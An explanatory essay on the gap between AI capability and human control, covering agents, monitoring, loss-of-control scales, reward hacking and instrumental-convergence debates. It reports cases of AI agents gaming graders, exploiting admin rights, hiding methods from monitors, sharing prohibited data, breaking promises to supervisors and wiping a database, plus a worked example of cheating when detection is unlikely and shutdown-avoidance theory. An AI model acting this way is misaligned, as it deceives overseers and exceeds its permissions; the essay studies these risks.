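# The gap between AI capability and human control: why a powerful, goal-directed system that is not fully understood is considered dangerous

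## What is the gap between capability and control?

The capability-control gap is the difference between what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can bring about and what the people who run it can foresee, limit and stop. Researchers in AI safety use the idea to explain how a system could do serious harm even though nobody built it or asked it to do so. The danger arises when a system is able enough to pursue a goal by itself and its operators can neither predict how it will do so nor reliably step in when it acts badly. A very able system may be safe to use under close supervision, and an unsupervised system with little ability may be no worse than a nuisance.

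### From a trained model to an agent

A modern AI model learns its behaviour through training instead of being programmed line by line. The model is a large network of simple processing units, and its behaviour depends on the strengths of the connections between them, called weights. A training algorithm adjusts the weights when the network gets an example wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages of training. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound through the network for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge but no particular job. Post-training then shapes the model for use, partly through imitation of good examples and partly through reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more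 likely. The reward may come from people who rate the answers, or from an automatic check on whether a sum is right or a program works. Many models also learn to write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act.

The developer chooses the examples and the reward, but not how the model learns to earn that reward. If a shortcut earns the same reward as doing the task properly, training strengthens the shortcut too. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns the reward or score in a way its designers did not intend.

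A model by itself only produces outputs such as text. Developers turn it into an AI agent by connecting it to tools (a web browser, a command line, a store of notes) and letting it work through many steps towards a task without a person directing each one. The connecting software carries out the action the model proposes and returns the result, which the model uses to propose its next action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) identifies an agent's ability to act and directly affect the systems it uses as the important difference from earlier generative models.

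A model that can describe how to delete a file cannot delete one until somebody gives it the tool and the permission, so the same model can be harmless in one system and dangerous in another. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, therefore argue that an assessment should often examine the whole deployed system: the model, the software that runs its actions, its memory, its tools, its passwords and its surroundings.

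Models that are good at finding and exploiting security weaknesses are the clearest present case of the gap. Their skill is easy to measure. In a typical cyber evaluation, the tester hides a protected piece of data, called the flag, and checks whether the model retrieves it. Their skill has also grown abruptly. The Singapore Consensus reports that new cyber-capable models raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent. This skill makes the models harder to control, because the barriers around an AI agent are also made of software. Testers usually run such a model in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from other systems, and a model that is good at breaking through security barriers is harder to contain there. In the summer of 2026, models under cyber evaluation acted against real organisations and people.

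### Ability, tendency and control

Capability is what a system can do when it tries, given its tools and permissions. Propensity is how often it does something it is capable of. A locksmith can open most of the front doors in a street but almost never opens one uninvited, so the capability is high while the propensity is close to zero. We can learn little about one by testing the other. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that showing a system can complete a task does not establish when it will attempt the task, how reliably it will succeed, or whether its deployment allows the harmful result.

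Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues what its developers intend. It belongs on the side of propensity, since it concerns how a system tends to use whatever abilities it has. (Other writers measure alignment against the wishes of users or of society as a whole, which can pull in different directions.)

According to the Singapore Consensus, control in engineering usually means managing a running system so that it behaves as desired despite disturbances and uncertainty, often through feedback, which means observing the system's behaviour and correcting it. Control of an AI system is the combined ability of people and safeguards to evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt it.

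Testers try to establish, largely before a system is used, what it can do and what it tends to do. Reward hacking makes this harder because a model can score highly without doing the task. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested, is also a problem, since good behavior in a test may then be weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio et al.) describes both as problems testers already face.

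Once the system is running, people or other programs can monitor its actions, outputs and chain of thought. The chain of thought is useful but imperfect evidence, because models have given logical arguments for answers they actually took from hints they should not have used. Constraints, by contrast, remove options. An agent with read-only access to a database cannot alter the records, whatever it tends to do. Operators use constraints to rule out unsanctioned actions, meaning actions outside the scope they set or meant to set. An operator who forgot to forbid an action has still not approved it.

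Interruption has the most preconditions of any part of control, although it sounds like the simplest. A human reviewer needs usable evidence, time to assess it, the authority to step in and a means of changing the outcome. If any of these is missing, approval becomes "largely formal", as Sienicki and Sienicki put it.

All four activities depend on understanding the system. Testers have to know which behaviour to look for, and monitors have to know which signs mean trouble. Whoever sets the permissions has to know what an agent could do with each of them, and whoever holds the off switch has to know when to use it. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, could supply some of this understanding. Some developers already use it alongside their alignment tests, though the Singapore Consensus finds it unclear how much practical value it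 adds beyond simpler methods. Operators do not need to understand everything about a system. For example, they do not need to follow every internal computation of an agent that can only write to a scratch folder. But the less they understand, the more they have to rely on such constraints.

An AI system can be well aligned without being well controlled, and the reverse is also possible. For example, a company might give a maintenance agent full administrator rights over its servers, keep no log of what it does and have no procedure for halting it. Even if the agent is well aligned and does exactly what its developers want, it is poorly controlled, because if the next update changed its behaviour, nobody would notice until something broke. A coding agent with a strong tendency to cheat on its tests is misaligned, but it is well controlled if it works on a copy of the code, without internet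 access, and a person checks each change against tests that the agent has never seen. The company can still get useful work from it.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, accept the coding agent example but would dispute the maintenance agent example. They hold that robust alignment with the developers is sufficient for control, though not necessary, because a perfectly aligned system stays controllable. That is fair if we already know the system is perfectly aligned, but the company in the example cannot tell whether its agent is aligned or has merely caused no trouble yet. This is why we should treat control as something people and safeguards have, separate from the system's good behavior.

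### The argument in four premises

The case for worrying about the gap comes down to a short argument.

1. The system pursues goals by itself.
2. It can find effective methods that its operators did not think of.
3. The operators can neither predict those methods nor reliably stop them.
4. Some of those methods do serious harm.

It follows that the system can do serious harm that nobody intended and that its operators cannot count on preventing. The premises do not establish whether or how often the system will choose a harmful method, which is a question of propensity that needs separate evidence. They also do not require the system to be malicious, conscious, or more intelligent than humans in every field. Sienicki and Sienicki state that more limited systems can create hard control problems when people deploy them widely enough or connect them to consequential decisions.

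A system is goal-directed, in the modest sense used here, if it chooses actions for their expected contribution to an outcome and changes them when the first ones fail. A program that answers a question and stops is not goal-directed, and neither is an agent that halts for approval before every step or gives up at the first obstacle. Much useful software therefore falls outside the definition. So would the non-agentic guardrails that the Singapore Consensus lists among its research directions, which would estimate whether a proposed action breaks the rules without pursuing any goal themselves. The tendency of agents to lose track of long tasks is a weaker reason to doubt that they are goal-directed. The February 2026 safety report by Bengio and colleagues still described this tendency, but it also reported that the length of task agents could handle had doubled about every seven months since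 2019, so this weakness is not a lasting safeguard.

Operators can prevent a system from using unforeseen methods by limiting it to methods few enough to list. A ticket machine can't invent new methods, and an agent restricted to procedures that its operators wrote and checked has very little opportunity to do so. But this restriction can make an agent less useful, because customers often want methods they didn't foresee. For example, someone who uses an agent to search old software for flaws wants it to find the ones that human reviewers missed.

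The premise that operators cannot reliably predict or stop a system's harmful actions fails if they can do either. If they could predict every harmful method, they could block each in advance, and if they could always stop the system in time, they would not need to predict anything. Stopping it in time is the harder part, because a stop button works well against a slow process but does little about a message already sent or a backup already erased. However, "reliably" sets a high standard for the operators, and a critic may reasonably say that safeguards which catch nearly everything are good enough where the worst remaining accident is small.

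How much harm an agent can do depends more on its surroundings than on the model. An inventive, persistent agent that can only play checkers cannot do serious damage. Narrow permissions, reversible actions and low-stakes tasks all weaken the claim that some available method does serious damage, while access to payment systems, live networks or other people's computers strengthens it. For a cyber-capable agent with an internet connection, the first two premises are hard to deny, and the argument is about how good the safeguards are and how much damage the agent could do.

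### From Wiener's warning to an equation

The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised this worry in a lecture in December 1959, long before today's AI systems existed. An adapted version published in *Science* the following May, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), argued that a machine can produce things nobody put into it. Wiener's evidence was a program that learned to play checkers. After 10 to 20 hours of practice, it could beat the person who had programmed it, using tactics that person had not foreseen. Wiener held that the makers of such machines already lacked completely effective control over them.

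Wiener's main concern was speed. A machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so, and by then criticism no longer helps. He therefore argued that human understanding should develop in step with the machine's performance. He compared the problem to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which the muscles work but patients fall because they cannot sense where their limbs are. Similarly, an operator who has a working off switch but too little information "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". Wiener also gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner is bankrupted by unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

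Wiener therefore advised that if people use a machine "with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere once we have started it", they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. In present terms, people who cannot control a system have to rely entirely on its alignment, and Wiener did not suggest that this was desirable.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls the same worry the control problem. His *If We Succeed* (2022) begins with a 1951 lecture in which Alan Turing said that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. Russell defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of what others want or do. Humans have power over other species because of their intelligence. If they build machines more intelligent than themselves, they will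 somehow have to keep permanent control over something much stronger than they are. Russell attributes the problem to the common practice of giving machines fixed objectives, which people are bad at stating completely and correctly. A highly competent machine with an imperfectly stated objective is enough to cause a catastrophe. He proposes building machines that remain uncertain about the true objective and so have reason to defer to people.

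Russell's problem concerns future machines that far exceed human beings. The capability-control gap keeps the concern and drops the need for superiority. Sienicki and Sienicki, writing in October 2026, present it as related to Russell's problem but recast as a comparison between two quantities that may change at different speeds:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI(t) stands for the consequential capabilities of AI at time t in a specified deployment. C_control(t) stands for the combined capacity of developers, institutions, governments and technical safeguards to prevent harm by evaluating, monitoring, constraining and interrupting the AI. The gap, G(t), is C_AI(t) minus C_control(t), so by definition it widens if capability grows faster than control. Showing that capability is in fact outpacing control would require measuring both.

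Nobody can yet measure the gap between capability and control on one scale. Capability is measured in units such as tasks completed or weaknesses found, which can't be compared directly with measures of control such as the share of bad actions that a monitor catches or the minutes it takes to revoke a password. Converting both to an index from 0 to 1 does not help, as Sienicki and Sienicki observe, because the choice of scale and weights would then determine how large the gap appears and how fast it seems to grow. A genuine common scale would express each capability as a demand on a particular safeguard, then rate the safeguard against that demand. Even then, a single total could mislead. Excellent monitoring of an agent's emails does not protect an unguarded payment system, but the average of the two might still seem acceptable. In practice, an assessor would keep a separate requirement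 for each type of failure.

Suppose, even so, that capability and control could be measured on a common scale, and that the safeguards in some deployment became inadequate once the gap reached 10. (The numbers are invented; Sienicki and Sienicki allow for such a boundary but don't give it a value.) If capability rises from 20 to 26 while control rises from 18 to 20, the gap triples from 2 to 6, but the safeguards are still adequate because the gap started well below 10. An agent that becomes far better at programming while confined to a disposable copy of the code is an example. If capability instead rises from 50 to 60 while control rises from 35 to 45, the gap stays at 15 and the safeguards are inadequate throughout. A narrowing gap can also be unsafe if it is still 10 or more. Whether the gap is growing or shrinking matters less than how far it is from the point at which safeguards fail.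 The speed at which people can respond also matters.

The equation is best read as a reminder to consider two questions together. It doesn't give a safety threshold or a probability of disaster, and it isn't presented as doing so.

### Loss of control and its degrees

A wide gap between capability and control makes loss of control possible. The safety report by Bengio and colleagues defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. According to the report, this would require a system with capabilities that could undermine control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives it the access and opportunity to do so. Experts disagree widely on how likely this is. Some consider outcomes as bad as human extinction plausible, while others think that systems will never gain the necessary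 abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first.

Other definitions are much less strict. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Uuk and colleagues count it as loss of control when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the practical difference with a coding agent that wiped a company's entire production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. This was arguably a loss of control under the European wording, but not under the stricter definition, because people regained control easily.

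Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, propose treating loss of control as a matter of degree. They grade events by severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it is under way).

| Degree | What happens | Can people contain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, below the level of a national emergency | Yes, relatively easily |
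| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering | Yes, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost |
| Strict loss of control | Harm of the greatest severity, such as human extinction | No, it is permanent |

One proposed scale separates a deviation from a bounded loss with an economic threshold taken from a 2011 United States government risk assessment. That assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost $1 billion or more, which is about $1.4 billion adjusted for inflation. The upper boundary is existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

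The scheme rests on a review of 130 works. Only 40 scenarios in them met at least one of four published definitions of loss of control, and only 12 were concrete enough for a cost estimate. Four of those 12 ended in extinction. The two axes, severity and persistence, are less independent than they look, because Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both. This would make a severe but brief disaster hard to distinguish on their chart from a milder, longer one. They present the boundaries as aids to intuition rather than precise thresholds, which seems the right way to use them.

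The 12 scenarios range in cost from $30 billion to $550 trillion. A deviation costs less than $1.4 billion, so the reviewed literature contained no concrete example of one. The wiped database is almost certainly a deviation.

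## Why would a system with a harmless task choose harmful methods?

An agent can choose a harmful method because it works and nothing in the agent's instructions or training discourages it strongly enough. Given a goal, such as finishing a report or writing a program that passes its tests, the agent searches for a plan, sometimes by writing out options in its chain of thought and sometimes through learned habits about what tends to work. It favours the plans that best serve the goal as specified. A limit that nobody stated or rewarded doesn't affect its choice, and people leave most limits unstated because another person would take them for granted.

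Language models are a partial exception, because they pick up many unstated limits from the human writing they learn from. Russell imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone on Earth tumours, because that is the fastest way to run the trials. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) put this plan to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. But a model that knows about a limit may still cross it if its training rewarded getting results more than respecting limits.

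Reward hacking is the simplest form of the problem, and it is much older than language models. Thorstad describes an agent that had to minimise the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head. In goal misgeneralisation, a related failure, an agent learns a goal that fits its training but not new situations. For example, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to pursue the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

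An instrumental subgoal is something an agent seeks because it helps with another goal. Suppose an agent has to compile a sales report from a database it cannot open. Finding a password would help it finish, even though its instructions never mentioned passwords. Continuing to run would also help, since the agent cannot deliver the report if someone shuts it down first. A good employee might also ask for access and stay until the work is done. These subgoals become a problem when the agent pursues them in ways its operators would have forbidden.

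### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. An agent scores each plan by its chance of success minus a penalty of 2 times its chance of getting caught:

score = P(success) − 2 × P(caught)

The agent can work honestly, with no risk of getting caught. It can stop, which scores 0. It can also take an illicit route, such as copying the answer from a server it has no permission to use. The illicit route carries a 10 per cent chance of getting caught, so its expected penalty is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2.

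| Situation | Honest route | Stopping | Illicit route | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work succeeds 60% of the time, the illicit route 30% | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 | Works honestly |
| The task is impossible, and the illicit route succeeds 10% of the time | 0 | 0 | 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 | Stops |
| The task is impossible, and the illicit route succeeds 30% of the time | 0 | 0 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 | Takes the illicit route |

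When honest work succeeds 60 per cent of the time, the agent chooses the illicit route only if it would succeed more than 80 per cent of the time. A tester who used only solvable tasks would therefore see a well-behaved agent. On an impossible task, that threshold falls to 20 per cent, so the same agent may choose the illicit route even though its objective has not changed.

Added capability can also trigger the behaviour by itself. The only difference between the last two rows is that the agent has become better at the illicit route. A tester who saw the weaker agent stop might have concluded that it respected the rules, when in fact it only lacked the skill to break them profitably. (More skill usually improves honest work too. An agent whose honest work succeeds 90 per cent of the time would never take the illicit route, so the danger is greatest where honest work cannot succeed.)

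A heavier penalty helps less if a more capable agent can avoid detection. Suppose the penalty rises from 2 to 10. With a 10 per cent chance of getting caught, the expected penalty is 1 and the illicit route is never worthwhile. But if a more capable agent cuts that chance to 1 per cent, the expected penalty drops to 0.1 and the route becomes worthwhile again at a success rate of 30 per cent. A penalty for every use of the illicit route would not have this weakness, but developers can only penalise the violations they detect. In practice, a penalty for cheating may therefore teach an agent to avoid getting caught.

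Real models do not calculate a score like this, and many give some weight to honesty itself. The example shows only that bad behaviour can appear without any change in an agent's goal.

### How training can strengthen the habit

Training can also change what an agent tends to do. OpenAI found signs of this when it examined the models behind the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Its technical report, published in August, describes a training task in which an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original program. The agent could send inputs to the hidden program and compare the outputs. It found a flaw in the set-up that gave it direct access and submitted an exact copy. The copy earned a reward, which reinforced the behaviour.

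Another agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site and make it show a particular update time, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent explored widely, discovered that its browser had full administrator rights, and used them to change the time. This earned a reward too. OpenAI tries to repair faulty training tasks, but its training runs are so large that it cannot ensure every task has a legitimate solution.

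OpenAI then reviewed the chains of thought from millions of past runs. Cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. Over at least one of those training runs, agents also did more out-of-bounds probing, which means exploring or exploiting parts of the computing environment unrelated to their assigned tools. Most of the cheating was mundane, such as finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. OpenAI points out that developers often want an agent to find shortcuts, which makes it hard to decide what to penalise.

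Worse, the models sometimes tried to hide from the automated grader how they had obtained an answer. They were quite open about this in their chains of thought, and none of the attempts to manipulate the record of their actions that OpenAI observed changed the logs its graders and monitors use. In one run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as sharing prohibited data, rose sharply.

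These trends fit the idea that reward strengthened the habit, but they do not prove it. Agents become more capable as they train, so they might probe more just because probing works more often, as in the worked example. A second training run in which the same shortcuts earned nothing would help separate the two explanations. Both are probably partly right, since an agent must be able to find a shortcut before training can reward it.

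Persistence makes this worse. OpenAI found that its models rarely gave up on a task in the cyber evaluation, and that they could become more likely to join in unsanctioned activity as the task got harder and they did more reasoning. Developers value persistence because hard problems require it. But an agent that keeps going after it runs out of legitimate methods will eventually try illegitimate ones.

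### What experiments have found

OpenAI was explaining an incident after the fact, whereas experimenters can choose the temptation in advance. In an early experiment in 2025, Palisade Research showed reasoning models gaming a task built around chess, but one toy game was not enough to establish how general the behaviour was.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users would not want. In one, a sales agent is short of its quarterly quota and can reach it only by logging an invalid sale. In another, a model has to write a program that passes a set of tests, but the expected answer in one test is wrong. The model is allowed to submit nothing, so it doesn't have to cheat.

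Every leading model the researchers tested cheated at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 cheated most often and two Claude models least often (all of them have since been superseded). The researchers also compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. Cheating rose in all four, by between 32 and 170 per cent. The average rise was 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others, as we would expect if models learned to cheat during coding tasks and carried some of that behaviour over to other tasks.

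Part of the increase may also reflect skill rather than willingness, because some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder settings to cheat at all. Cheating rose slightly overall when models had more room to reason, although every model cheated less in at least one setting.

The researchers also tried telling models not to exploit a particular weakness, or letting them quit when they could not do the task. Both measures reduced cheating substantially but did not end it. OpenAI reports an even larger effect in its cyber evaluation, where running models with ChatGPT's production software and instructions could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Much of the problem therefore comes from unstated limits, but the cheating that continues after the limits are stated needs another explanation.

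One possible reason is reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines this as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs. A model can learn one narrow trick for passing tests without being a reward-seeker. The general tendency is harder to detect, because a reward-seeker and a model that shares its developers' aims behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

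Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two by changing what a model believed. They trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it could complete its coding task only by breaking that promise.

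They ran the experiment on snapshots of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a training run that included no safety training.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Before it saw any documents, the late snapshot had already broken the promise about as often as it did when it believed the grader rewards finishing, so that belief did not make an honest model dishonest. Its behaviour changed when it learned that the grader rewards honesty. We should be wary of good behaviour with this origin, because it may disappear when the model concludes that nobody is grading honesty any more.

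Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Over four snapshots, the model increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over that of users or leadership, though the rise was clear in some tests and weak or mixed in others. Its choices changed comparatively little when the documents set users against leadership, with no grader involved. The method also detected models known to have been trained to cheat on tests. This training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, but only from 2 to 15 points in the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

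The evidence on o3 comes from a single training run, and the snapshots were not the model that OpenAI released. Still, it counters part of Thorstad's argument from GPT-4o, because the model knew the right answer to a moral question and acted against it. In one transcript, the late snapshot recalled that leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, but it reasoned that the grader would want the tests to pass and broke the promise.

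### Does almost every goal lead to power-seeking?

The subgoals so far, such as getting a particular file or password, were specific to one task, but some subgoals may be useful for almost any goal. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would have basic drives, or "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis. On this thesis, achieving certain subgoals makes success more likely across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

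Survival is Bostrom's first example. An agent whose goal lies in the future can usually do more to achieve it if the agent still exists then. Bostrom doubted that "drive" was the right word. People have no drive to fill in their tax returns, but they do it because the consequences of not filing would disrupt most of their other plans.

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put the thesis on a mathematical footing in 2021. In their model, as Thorstad presents it, an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. The power of a state s is roughly the reward an agent can expect to obtain from there onwards, averaged over the different goals it might have:

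Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the value of the best plan that starts from s. R(s) is the reward for s itself, and the formula subtracts it because power concerns the future. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front keeps the total finite as γ approaches 1. E is the average over possible reward functions.

Turner and colleagues proved that states with more options tend to have more power. More exactly, suppose that one state offers every future that a second state offers, once we relabel the states, and perhaps others. Then at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards among the states favour the first state as favour the second. In a simplified example, an agent can end up in room A, in room B, or switched off, and the rewards 3, 1 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. Being switched off gets the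 3 in only two of them, so the best plan in the other four is to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues also conjectured that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

Thorstad accepts the theorem but denies that it supports predictions of catastrophe. Money would help him with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he has other values. An argument for catastrophe therefore has to show that agents would pursue power so far that humanity permanently lost control, not just that power is useful.

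Thorstad also objects to shuffling values among outcomes. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 did not come close to having those values swapped, because neither upbringing nor training assigns values at random. Thorstad then replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states in which an agent only counts sheep. By the theorem's logic, most agents should now choose to count sheep forever. Nobody believes that, so the number of available options must be a poor guide to what a trained agent will do.

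I find the objection to shuffling persuasive as a criticism of the theorem, but it does not make trained agents safe.

Training can select for the wrong behavior, as it did when OpenAI's agents earned rewards for copying a hidden program.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that an agent's goals are random, assigns a random value to every way the world could turn out, and works out which choices would be rational. In a single choice between two acts, each is equally likely to be the better one. With more options, there is a bias towards acts that leave less to chance, because the best of several options usually has an extreme value, while a gamble averages over many outcomes and so usually has a middling one. Gallow also finds biases towards keeping one's present desires and towards having more choices later, but none towards survival, resources or technology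 as such. For example, an agent that only wants to bring you a quart of milk quickly would waste time by hoarding resources first.

These results depend on which decisions Gallow considers. Access and money are useful because of what an agent can do with them later, and a one-off choice leaves that out. The bias towards having more choices later is closer to Bostrom's idea, though Gallow denies that it is a bias towards power in any ordinary sense. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, argues that the thesis contains some truth but may predict little, except about agents that are already close to near-absolute power.

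The capability-control gap is still a concern even if the critics are right about most possible agents. The concern requires only that a particular agent, with no honest way to finish its task, sometimes gains from access that nobody gave it. The milk-fetching agent has no use for extra resources while the shop is open, but a key would help it if the shop were locked.

### Are failures on long tasks merely incoherent?

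A different objection is that failing agents may not be pursuing anything. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, argue that as AI systems take on harder tasks, their failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error and variance is the inconsistent part. If a model answers the same question 30 times and always picks the same wrong option, its error is all bias. If its wrong answers are scattered among the options, much of the error is variance. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which ranges from 0 (all bias) to 1 (all variance).

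They measured it on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of variance became. Size had a less regular effect. In one family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions but less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that minimises a mathematical function. As those models grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

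Critics question how much this shows about dangerous behaviour. In *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, a pseudonymous writer, RobertM, points out that the paper measures incoherence as a share of a model's error, not an amount, so a very capable model with tiny errors could still score as highly incoherent. In the discussion that followed, the researchers agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name for their measure and that some of their writing had overstated the implications, but they defended the link with task length as extremely robust. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that part of this link may come from the questions rather than the models, because a long chain of plausible reasoning may be able to justify more of the possible answers than a short one.

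Hägele and colleagues state the more important limitation themselves. They believe that their tasks had no serious flaws in how success was defined, but they worry that where developers specify the reward badly, consistent error would come to dominate as models improve and other sources of error shrink. OpenAI's training tasks had flaws of this kind. An agent that copies a hidden program to earn its reward is doing what training rewarded, even if it is erratic elsewhere.

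An agent's actions can also vary while its goal stays the same. On an impossible task, an agent might search for a password in one attempt, look for a copy of the answer in the next and try to alter the test in a third. All of these actions serve the same end, and an agent that tries more of them is more likely to find one that works. OpenAI's finding that unsanctioned activity could rise with the amount of reasoning is consistent with this explanation, but also with the simpler one that longer runs leave more time for accidents.

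Inconsistent failures can do serious harm too. Suppose an agent does something destructive in one run out of 200. A company that starts 10,000 runs a day should expect about 50 destructive ones, but a tester who tried the agent 20 times would probably have seen none.

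## Why can the operators not predict its methods?

Operators may fail to foresee an agent's methods because it may be more skilled at the task than they are. Nobody can work out most of its behaviour by inspecting its weights, and it will also meet situations that no test included.

These problems can occur separately. Programmers wrote every line of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but they could not foresee its moves. A small neural network that reads handwritten postcodes may be worse at reading than its developers, yet they still cannot explain why it mistakes a particular 7 for a 1. An ordinary payroll program is neither highly skilled nor opaque, but it can still fail the first time a company hires someone on 29 February. A tool that displayed a model's internal workings would help developers explain the misread postcode but would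 do little to help them predict the chess moves.

### Skill: knowing who will win but not how

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into this problem when he tried to write about the first human with amplified intelligence. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes the start of the editor's rejection letter: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can tell readers that a character is a genius, but cannot write the character's best ideas without thinking of them first.

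Arbital is a reference site on AI alignment, and the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote much of it. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* gives the general rule that when a task is too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. If you could always predict Deep Blue's next chess move, you could play as well as Deep Blue against Kasparov by making the move it would make in your position. Since you can't play that well, there must be some of its moves you cannot predict.

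You might still guess most of a chess program's moves, including obvious ones like recapturing a queen. But you will tend to guess wrong where the program calculates further ahead than you do, and those moves often decide the game.

As a chess program improves, its moves become harder to predict, but the result of the game becomes easier to predict. Arbital calls this Vingean uncertainty and illustrates it with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. In every position, you write down your odds for Deep Blue's next move, perhaps 50 per cent for a capture, 30 per cent for a retreat and smaller chances for the rest, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those odds. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both players, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. A move you thought very unlikely is probably a blunder if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it,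 the move probably has an advantage you missed.

An operator who treats a skilled agent's surprising steps as random errors will misjudge them, because these steps are more likely to work than random errors, which mostly fail.

In chess, knowing the result is enough because an unusual way of winning hurts nobody. But when an agent has to compile a sales report, its operators can be fairly confident that the report will arrive without knowing whose password the agent used to get the figures. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state of the world and that the great majority of them are unsafe. The paper does not prove that most paths are unsafe, and it is hard to say how one should count them. A weaker claim is enough here, which is that as an agent becomes more skilled, its operators can be more confident of getting the outcome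 they asked for but less confident about anything they did not specify.

### How much does the argument from skill prove?

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, presents the argument as an impossibility proof. If a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, defined as a system smarter than any person, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the system. This contradicts the definition, so no person can predict precisely and consistently what such a system will do, even if they know its final goals.

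The proof's weak step is the inference that anyone who can predict a decision must be as smart as whoever made it. A reader commenting on Arbital's article on Vinge's Principle points out that we could find Deep Blue's exact move by working through its calculations by hand. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person who checked one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its work. The prediction would be exact but too late to be useful. The proof therefore rules out only a person making such predictions unaided and in time.

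Operators can test the agent, which roughly means running a copy of it and watching what it does. The copy is a good guide if it meets the same situation as the original, so predicting the agent's methods depends on which situations the tests cover rather than on the operators' skill.

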